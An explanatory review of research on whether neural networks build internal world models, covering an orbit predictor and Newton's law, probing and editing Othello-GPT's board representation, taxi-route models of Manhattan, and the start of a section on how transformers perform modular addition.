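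None of this evidence shows how often errors occur in everyday use. The prompts for the October collection were deliberately weighted towards jointed bodies and objects in contact, which expose structural errors, so its share of bad images would overstate how often a typical user sees one. The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) uses an AI judge that passes or fails each image on its anatomy, so an image with one missing finger counts the same as one with several malformed limbs.

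The same paper tests a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing where locality comes from. The researchers made pairs of pictures, deliberately damaging the anatomy in one of each pair, and fine-tuned a generator to prefer the undamaged one. The fine-tuned generator made substantially fewer anatomical errors on prompts it hadn't seen. A misplaced finger occupies few pixels and adds little to the ordinary denoising loss, but when two pictures differ mainly in that finger, it determines which one the training favours.

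## A planetary orbit predictor and Newton's law

No one can write a formula for what a hand should look like, which makes an image generator hard to check. Planetary orbits do have a formula. Isaac Newton published it in 1687, and it gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ that are a distance $r$ apart:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

$G$ is a constant, and the force pulls the planet straight towards the star. Dividing the force by $m_1$ gives the planet's acceleration, and applying that acceleration over many short intervals traces the orbit.

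Predicting an orbit doesn't require Newton's law. Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and added rules for its speed and period. For one planet and one star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force give the same positions. Newton's law also applies to other problems, such as the path of a cannonball or the height of the tides, where Kepler's rules don't help. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, draws the contrast in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025): "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

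A network trained on planetary positions could predict them very accurately either by learning Newton's mechanics or by reproducing patterns in the data without learning the mechanics. Vafa and colleagues trained such a network and concluded that it had not learned Newton's mechanics. Two other groups have since disputed what that result means.

### The orbit predictor

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star between half and five times the sun's mass. Vafa and colleagues gave the orbits shapes typical of known planets around other stars. They left out the planets' slight pull on one another, so each planet moves as if it were the only one orbiting its star. Half of the sequences list positions at one-week intervals, and the other half at six-month intervals.

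To turn this into next-token prediction, they divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. The axes run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the sun), so each bin is about 0.014 AU wide, or roughly two million kilometres. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens. On solar systems that weren't in its training data, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

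### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues test for transfer with what they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a network on datasets that are each too small to determine the answers for new inputs, so the network's answers for those inputs indicate which inputs it treats as alike.

The simplest version of the probe needs a finite number of states and yes-or-no answers. One of Vafa and colleagues' examples is an object that moves along a row of five positions. The input is a list of moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the position where the object ends up. Starting from the left end, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to the second position. The probe has four steps:

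1. Assign each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on 100 sequences with these labels.
3. Record the copy's answers on new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The accuracy of any one copy doesn't matter here, because a small dataset allows many reasonable extensions. The probe measures how often two inputs get the same answer across all the copies. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and let $m_D(x)$ be the answer from the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The two scores are

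$$\text{respecting state} = P\bigl[m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr]$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1-P\bigl[m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\bigr]$$

Both are necessary because a network that always outputs 0 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish states. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

On a row of five positions, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet both networks' top prediction was always a legal move. Scores were high when the row had two or three positions and fell as it got longer. Models of the board game Othello also did poorly on the probe.

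Orbits have a continuous range of states, so the orbit version of the probe measures how far apart two predictions are. The state consists of the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses. Each small dataset pairs 100 sequences with numbers that are a linear function of the state, and the researchers fine-tune one copy of the orbit predictor on each of 100 such datasets. For any two new inputs, they then average the squared difference between the predictions over all the copies:

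$$d(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[(m_D(x)-m_D(x'))^2\bigr]$$

They calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The two sets of distances didn't match, so the orbit predictor doesn't extend the datasets as the oracle does. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

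### The force test

Force is a natural choice for a new task because anyone who knows the state can calculate it in one line. Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the predictor on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well with the same amount of data.

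A larger test covered 10,000 systems with one planet each and used only the strength of the force. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers. Their program could combine $r$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each, which the paper calls galaxies:

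| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law all five times, so the search was able to find it.

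One objection is that a network can't infer the planet's mass, $m_1$, from positions, although the force depends on it, because a light planet follows practically the same path whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by adding two true forces from every test system to the fine-tuning data. Two values are enough to determine the product of the masses, after which the force varies only with $r$ along the orbit. They also trained a new predictor on an easier case, pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The formula fitted to its forces was $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which decreases with distance but is still wrong.

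The five formulas are easy to over-interpret because symbolic regression always returns a formula, however badly it fits. All the predictions came from one fine-tuned network, and the five samples were random draws from the same test set. If the network had followed a single compact but wrong law, the search should have found something close to that law each time. Five unrelated formulas suggest that no short formula described the predictions well, and that chance differences between the samples determined which one the search returned. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had built a different law for each sample, but the formulas are equally consistent with a network that predicts forces badly. The contrast with the oracle is much better evidence than the formulas.

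An appendix reports a similar test of three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to recover Newton's law. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fitted force was proportional to one of the masses and didn't depend on distance. All three models had certainly encountered Newton's law in their training text, so the result illustrates that a model can have a formula available and still not apply it to unlabelled numbers. But this is weak evidence about current language models, because the test covered only five systems and much stronger models have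 since replaced all three.

### A distorted map of space

The first reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traces part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which is random at the start of training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent in space, but their embeddings start out no more similar than those of any other two bins, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are neighbours.

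Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the orbit predictor that Vafa's group had released, to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding. The probe reached an $R^2$ of about 0.86 on both axes. The embeddings put the bins in roughly the right order but scrambled the fine detail, so a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Newton's law depends on distance, and a network can't calculate distances accurately without accurate positions.

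To find out what controls the quality of this map, they trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error in the map followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplies the error by about 2.5, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. At the full scale of 7,000 bins, adding more data helped less and less, while cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. But with very few bins, the predicted positions are coarse, so the best number is a compromise.

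The distorted map is probably only part of the explanation. The same network predicts positions almost perfectly, so it must have access to accurate spatial information in some form. A linear probe on the embeddings misses information stored nonlinearly (a possibility the paper acknowledges) and information that later layers reconstruct.

The simplest remedy is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which removes the need for a learned map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues offer a likely reason. When a network generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors accumulate. Bins limit this by restricting every prediction to a fixed set of values. Continuous coordinates have no such limit, and simulated planets often crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity.

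To solve this, they added random noise to the past positions during training but still trained the network to predict the correct next position. This teaches the network to compensate for small errors in its inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates did better than bins at every training set size they tried. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, as in the original experiment.

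### Ellipses or forces

Even with these repairs, the network didn't represent force precisely. Liu and colleagues found that this depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network can use.

Newton's mechanics needs very little history. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $M$ is the star's mass, then for short steps

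$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} - GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_i}{|\mathbf{r}_i|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The third bends the path towards the star by an amount set by the force law. Two positions are therefore enough to calculate the next one. Kepler's method uses a long stretch of the orbit to determine the ellipse, then continues around it.

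The researchers trained networks with different context lengths on simulated orbits of a single planet. They then searched every layer for linear directions that corresponded to the force or to the shape of the ellipse. For the ellipse they used the lengths of its two axes and a vector that points along the long axis and gives the degree of elongation. These are the best $R^2$ values:

| Context length | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
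|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew. A context of 100 positions covers at least one full orbit of every planet in this dataset, so a network that uses all of it has data from the whole ellipse.

The Keplerian networks also predicted more accurately. Longer contexts gave lower errors over many steps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a chain of small force calculations. If a network has a long history and only has to predict positions, fitting an ellipse gives a lower training loss than calculating forces. More training on the same task would then improve its ellipse fitting without bringing it closer to using Newton's law.

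In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu compares this to judging where a ball will land, which people do well without solving Newton's equations. On this view, several world models can fit one task equally well, and only a wider range of tasks can distinguish them. For example, ellipses describe planetary orbits but don't help with chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. Liu also suggests restricting only some of a transformer's attention to the last few steps, because a hard limit on the whole network would harm performance on tasks that need a long memory, such as generating video.

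The Newtonian result depends on a simplification in this dataset, where the star's pull has the same strength in every system ($GM = 1$), so the force depends only on the planet's current position. In Vafa's data the star's mass varies tenfold, so two positions wouldn't be enough to determine the force. Two positions give the planet's velocity, but detecting the change in velocity caused by the star's pull takes at least three. A short context should still favour forces over ellipses in Vafa's data, but the experiment with two positions doesn't demonstrate this.

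A network can also fit Kepler's laws fairly easily. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated positions and velocities, without physical labels. Its internal components oscillate at lower frequencies for larger orbits, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. But any model that tracks each orbit's frequency correctly will produce this exponent, because the orbits themselves obey the law. The result therefore shows that the model encodes orbital frequency, but not that it contains a general rule connecting frequency to size.

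### Reading the force from a frozen network

In the second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so testing a fine-tuned network doesn't test the original. They repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-weight transformer and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the transformer's weights unchanged. The probe predicts the force at the next step from the activations after most of the network's layers. The probe's own weights are the same at every time step, which limits how much of the physics it could compute by itself.

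They evaluated each method on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range:

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Small nonlinear network as the probe | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| A separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3 |
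| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The low score on raw positions shows that the probe couldn't have calculated the force from the coordinates alone, so the network must have done much of the nonlinear computation. A more powerful, nonlinear probe did no better overall, which suggests that the force is already close to a linear function of the activations. The nonlinear probe's advantage in earlier layers disappeared in deeper ones.

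There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.91 figure. Internò and colleagues chose the layer by comparing results on the same 50 test sets, which tends to overstate the best layer's score. They also don't list an untrained copy of the network among their controls. Even a network with random weights transforms its inputs nonlinearly, which can sometimes help a linear probe.

The frozen probe did well on most planets in our solar system, with correlations above 0.85. The exceptions were Venus, where the correlation fell to about 0.4, and Uranus, where it was about 0.8 but the predicted strength was off by about 70%. The fully fine-tuned network did far worse. For Jupiter, its correlation was about −0.9, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

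### What fine-tuning changed

To see why fine-tuning did so badly, Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after it. The early layers barely changed. In the deeper layers, the weights changed by about 10%, and the activations ended up with little resemblance to the originals (a similarity score below 0.2, where 1 means the two sets of activations are equivalent). The researchers then looked at the neurons that had changed most and how closely they followed given physical quantities. The best correlation among these neurons fell by about 0.15 for speed and for distance from the star, but it didn't fall for mass.

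The paper calls this erasure, which is too strong for a drop of 0.15, but the drop does show that fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of the quantities needed to calculate force. A network that no longer represents distance well can't apply an inverse-square law, whatever it had learned before.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The same paper describes networks that were trained to predict a simulated supernova and did so badly. A linear probe for the internal energy of the gas correctly failed, with a correlation of about 0.2 and an average error of 140%. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71 and the error was 18%. The network had learned the task during fine-tuning, so its success wasn't evidence of what it had learned in its original training.

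Internò and colleagues blame the damage to the orbit predictor on narrow fine-tuning data. Every star in their copy of the dataset has exactly one solar mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses. They argue that fine-tuning on such narrow data encourages the model to use shortcuts based on constants such as mass, at the expense of quantities that change along the orbit.

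This explanation fits the first of Vafa's force tests, which used only our own solar system, but not the second. The five strange formulas came from the second test's main fine-tuning set, whose 9,000 systems had stars of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses, like the original training data. Narrow data therefore can't have caused these formulas, including the first, which Internò and colleagues use as their example of what fine-tuning does to a network.

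Other differences make it hard to say how much damage fine-tuning did in the original study. Internò and colleagues list a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, of 0.001 for adapting the network. Vafa and colleagues had used 0.0002 for their solar-system test after trying rates up to 0.0005, and larger steps could do more damage. The frozen probe of Internò and colleagues also seems to have had better data, since they describe its training set as 10,000 orbits like those in the original training. Part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may come from the data and the step size. A fair comparison would train the probe and the fine-tuned network on the same examples.

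Symbolic regression gave the frozen network a better result than the fine-tuned one, but not a clean recovery of Newton's law. The search produced seven candidate formulas for the probe's output, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

$$F \approx \frac{0.1}{r^2} + \sin(\dots)$$

The paper treats the sine term as residual noise. The product of the masses doesn't appear as a factor. In a simpler candidate, $1/(1/r+1.16)$, the force grows with distance, whereas gravity weakens. The inverse-square term counts in the network's favour, but researchers who didn't already know Newton's law would have had little reason to keep it and discard the sine term.

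### Whether the three papers conflict

The three papers mostly test different things, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on new tasks to test whether Newton's state is transferable. The two replies tested whether a network encodes particular quantities.

The replies found nearly the same thing about encoding but describe it differently. Internò and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, which means that their frozen probe can account for at most about 83% of the variation in force, and they present this as the recovery of a physical law. Liu and colleagues obtained about 90% for their network with a long context, yet they call that network Keplerian. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because they come from different networks and different data, but in both cases the activations contain an approximate form of the force. We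 should expect this of any accurate orbit predictor. The force depends on the masses and the planet's distance, so a network that tracks distance to predict an ellipse will also carry some information about force.

Neither finding contradicts the original experiment, which didn't examine the network's internal representations. The experiment showed only that the fine-tuned network didn't predict gravitational forces, though Liu and colleagues summarize it as showing that these forces fail to emerge in the internal representations.

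The second reply undermines one part of the original argument. Vafa and colleagues conclude from the network's poor performance after fine-tuning that it had learned piecemeal heuristics. That doesn't follow if fine-tuning can damage what the network had learned. Their narrower finding still holds, because they define a foundation model as a learning procedure that takes a dataset and returns a predictor, which makes fine-tuning part of what they test. An engineer who adapts the orbit predictor in the usual way will get poor force predictions, whether the original network lacked the right features or lost them during fine-tuning. Freezing the network and training a linear readout is a different procedure, and it seems to transfer better for force.

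The first reply suggests another reason for the low scores. The orbit version of the probe used linear functions of Newton's variables, such as velocity. The size and orientation of an ellipse also describe an orbit, but their relation to velocity is complicated. A network that represents orbits completely and accurately as ellipses could therefore extend the small datasets differently from the oracle. A low score is good evidence that the network lacks Newton's world model, but weaker evidence that it has no world model at all. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a world model specified in advance.

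None of the three papers shows whether an orbit predictor uses force to predict positions. Testing this would require an intervention, such as increasing the encoded force and checking whether the predicted next position moves towards the star by the amount that Newton's law requires. The network with a context of two positions is the most likely to pass, because it can't predict accurately without calculating something equivalent to the acceleration. Another test would be to give the planet a sudden push partway through its orbit. A network that calculates forces could continue from the planet's new position and velocity, but one that fits an ellipse to the whole history would make errors because it would include positions from before the push. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian networks would handle unfamiliar situations like this better.

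*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) reports a related behavioural test of an orbit predictor trained on next tokens. The researchers added another planet that exerted no force on the first. The first planet's true orbit was unchanged, and a network that worked out each planet's motion from the star's pull alone would have ignored the extra planet. But the predictor's mean squared error for the first planet rose from 5.5 to about 197 square AU, a typical error of 14 AU instead of 2.4. Listing the planets in a different order raised the squared error to 352. A more accurate version of the predictor had the same weakness, and its error rose from 0.66 to about 5. The problem went away when the researchers ran the predictor separately on each planet and its star, but that procedure assumes that the planets don't affect one another.

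## A model of Othello games and the board it never sees

An intervention could show whether an orbit predictor uses force. Researchers have already run the equivalent test on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on games of Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced the model in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

Othello is played with black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, starting with four discs in the centre. A player must place each new disc so that an unbroken line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which keep changing during the game.

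### Training on moves alone

Othello-GPT's training data are lists of moves such as E3 or C5. Each of the 60 playable squares is one token, and the network starts with no information about which squares are neighbours, or even that there is a board. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

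They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes that were small nonlinear networks got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

However, a nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than Othello-GPT, computed the board. The untrained network provides some evidence against this, because its activations also carry some information about the moves, but the probe couldn't compute an accurate board from them.

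### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely settled the matter by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe at the best layer classified 99.6% of squares correctly, or about one error every four boards, compared with about 75% for black and white.

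The two sets of labels contain the same information, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. Let $m$ be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't multiply $m$ by $t$. The network's labels also suit the game because the same rules apply to both players.

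### Changing one disc

A readable board could still be irrelevant to the network's predictions. To find out, researchers change the board inside the network and leave the list of moves alone. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the disc on E6 changes from white to black. With the simpler method of Nanda and colleagues, the test goes like this:

1. Give the network an unfinished game in which E6 is white and it is black's turn, so the probe reads E6 as "yours".
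2. Use an ordinary Othello program to list the moves that would be legal if E6 were black. Call the number of these moves $N$.
3. While the network processes the latest move, push its activations $x$ in the direction that the probe associates with "mine" on E6. If that direction is $v$ and the strength of the push is $\alpha$, the new activations are $x' = x + \alpha v$.
4. Repeat the push at every layer, then compare the network's $N$ most probable moves with the list from step 2.

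Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit because later layers can undo a single change. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

The score counts illegal moves among the top $N$ and legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 test cases, it averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 therefore means that at least 95% of the cases had no errors.

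Li and colleagues' original method, which adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed the new disc, left 0.12 errors on average, and only 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce. The second result shows most convincingly that the network both encodes the board and uses it, because the network can't have memorized the legal moves for a board that never occurs in its training data.

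The network may not rely only on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. But editing the internal board still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably combines the board with such shortcuts.

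Other groups have found similar internal boards in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, learned the board's layout from Othello games. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear. They could edit a network's internal board in one game almost as well with a probe trained on the other game as with a probe trained on the same game.

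### Many small rules

An ordinary program would work out the state of the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a game this way would take one layer per move.

A 2024 analysis concluded that the network instead uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work, a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in line, B4 and C4, are occupied. The neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", the colour of the player who has just moved. This is correct if the move trapped the discs on B4 and C4. If the move trapped discs in another direction instead, other rules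 have to outweigh the mistake.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. To test whether these neurons affected the model's predictions, the researchers switched off the ones that responded to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell by 0.062 on average when that pattern was present, and by 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. The probability fell below a tenth of its original value in about a third of the cases with the pattern, compared with 8% of the cases without it. The neurons contribute to the prediction, but the modest effect suggests that other mechanisms do too.

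These heuristics are consistent with Othello-GPT representing the board, since they are one way to compute it, and the editing experiments show that the result affects the predictions. But they are evidence against the idea that the network stores the game's rules compactly. The rule for a legal move fits in one sentence, whereas the network has separate detectors for different squares and directions. Some of this duplication may be unavoidable in a network that has to check every square at once.

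### Boards that allow the same moves

It is less clear whether what a network learns about the board transfers to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer and four other types of network on Othello games. Every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time according to the paper's table, or about 90% according to its text. They then applied their inductive bias probe by fine-tuning the networks on small datasets with a random label for each board.

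The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same answer when two games led to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training therefore made the network more likely to treat different boards alike, even though the trained network predicted legal moves almost perfectly.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network groups boards by what can happen next. They call this grouping the next-token partition. In Othello, two boards are in the same group whenever they have exactly the same legal moves.

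For example, suppose it is my turn and each of the three squares next to an occupied corner is either empty or holds one of my discs. The corner disc could help me trap discs only if a line of the opponent's discs started right beside it. There is no such line, so my legal moves are the same whether the corner is black or white. The corner's colour may matter a great deal a few moves later, but it makes no difference to the next prediction. A transformer can look back at the whole list of moves for each prediction, so it could leave the colour undetermined until it matters.

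The probe's results fit this explanation. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling apart boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 at telling apart boards that didn't, and the other four types of network showed the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

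As with orbits, fine-tuning may have damaged the network. The test was also narrow, since all its inputs came from 210 ten-move openings that used the same moves in different orders. Another experiment in the same paper shows that the network had learned more than the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which player had more discs, which the legal moves alone don't determine. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without the Othello training. Fine-tuning can therefore use what the network learned about the board, but the network doesn't rely on the board by default when a small dataset fits more than one answer.

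### Directions through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

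They therefore compared longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a network should accept the same continuations after both, and if they lead to different states, it should accept some continuations after one and not the other. They applied these tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route lists a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The pickup and drop-off points came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes between them. Some were shortest paths, some were shortest paths found after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the rest were random walks.

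| Training data | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect world model would score 1 on both tests. The Othello-GPT in the editing experiments, trained on random games, comes close. The version trained on championship games does badly, but its training set was more than 100 times smaller. The amount of data doesn't explain everything, since there were more than ten times as many traffic routes as plain shortest paths, and training on them hardly improved the scores. Random moves probably help because they lead to situations that skilled players and efficient drivers avoid.

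The taxi networks gave good directions under normal conditions, and the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With 1% of turns replaced, only 66% of the shortest-path network's routes were valid, and with 10% replaced, only 6% were. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, but it failed on about half of its routes when three-quarters of the turns were replaced.

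To draw the street map implied by a network's directions, the researchers started with Manhattan's real intersections and streets and added a street only when the directions included a turn that didn't exist. Even the random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could only exist as flyovers. The researchers then drew a map from correct routes with turns changed at random to match the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

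### A map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In a test equivalent to flipping an Othello disc, they took cases where the taxi was one turn from its destination, subtracted the activation direction for its current intersection, and added the one for another intersection where a different turn was correct. The network switched to that turn in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the added direction belonged to a random intersection.

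The network also encoded most of the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and then gave the network a legal turn, the feature for the correct next intersection increased the most in 76.6% of cases and was among the five largest increases in 93.3%. A separate feature encoded the direction of the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

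Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in how the network tracks its location on this map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true location weakens, the signal for another can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal only there. This happened most often on long trips, far from the destination. The training routes started about nine moves from their destinations, while the trips used to draw the map had a median distance of 32. These mistakes aren't random, so the 2024 check, which used random errors, doesn't rule them out.

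When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of long trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on routes with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for accepting the same continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Mistakes in tracking location therefore cause some of the network's errors, but many errors remained even when the researchers supplied the correct location after every move.

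Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections allowing the same turns tend to have similar patterns of activity, which is close to the next-token partition. This makes many mix-ups harmless, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is also legal at the right one. In a smaller network that they followed through training, this grouping appeared before the network could reliably tell individual intersections apart. They measured only taxi networks, but if Othello networks store boards in a similar way, that could explain those networks' scores on the inductive bias probe. A few fine-tuning examples might not be enough to separate boards with similar activity, even if the network does distinguish them.

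The defence of the map doesn't apply to the networks trained on efficient routes. In the network trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and a probe recovered only 23.5% of the connections between them. The original conclusion that this network lacks an accurate street map still seems right.

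## How language models add numbers

Addition is easier to study than street maps or board positions because researchers can check every answer to a small sum and predict what different methods of adding would look like inside a network. A network could get sums right by storing a table of answers, by combining rough guesses, or by applying a method that works for any pair of numbers.

### Addition as rotation

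The best-understood case is addition on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 = 37. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate token, so the network started with no information about the order of the numbers.

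The trained network represents each number as an angle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle $k$ times. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two rotations. For 100 + 50 at $k = 14$, leaving out complete turns, it works like this:

1. The embeddings give 100 an angle of 140.2° and 50 an angle of 70.1°, each in the form of a cosine and a sine.
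2. The attention and neuron layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle, 210.3°, using two identities from school trigonometry, where $\alpha$ is the first number's angle and $\beta$ is the second's:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

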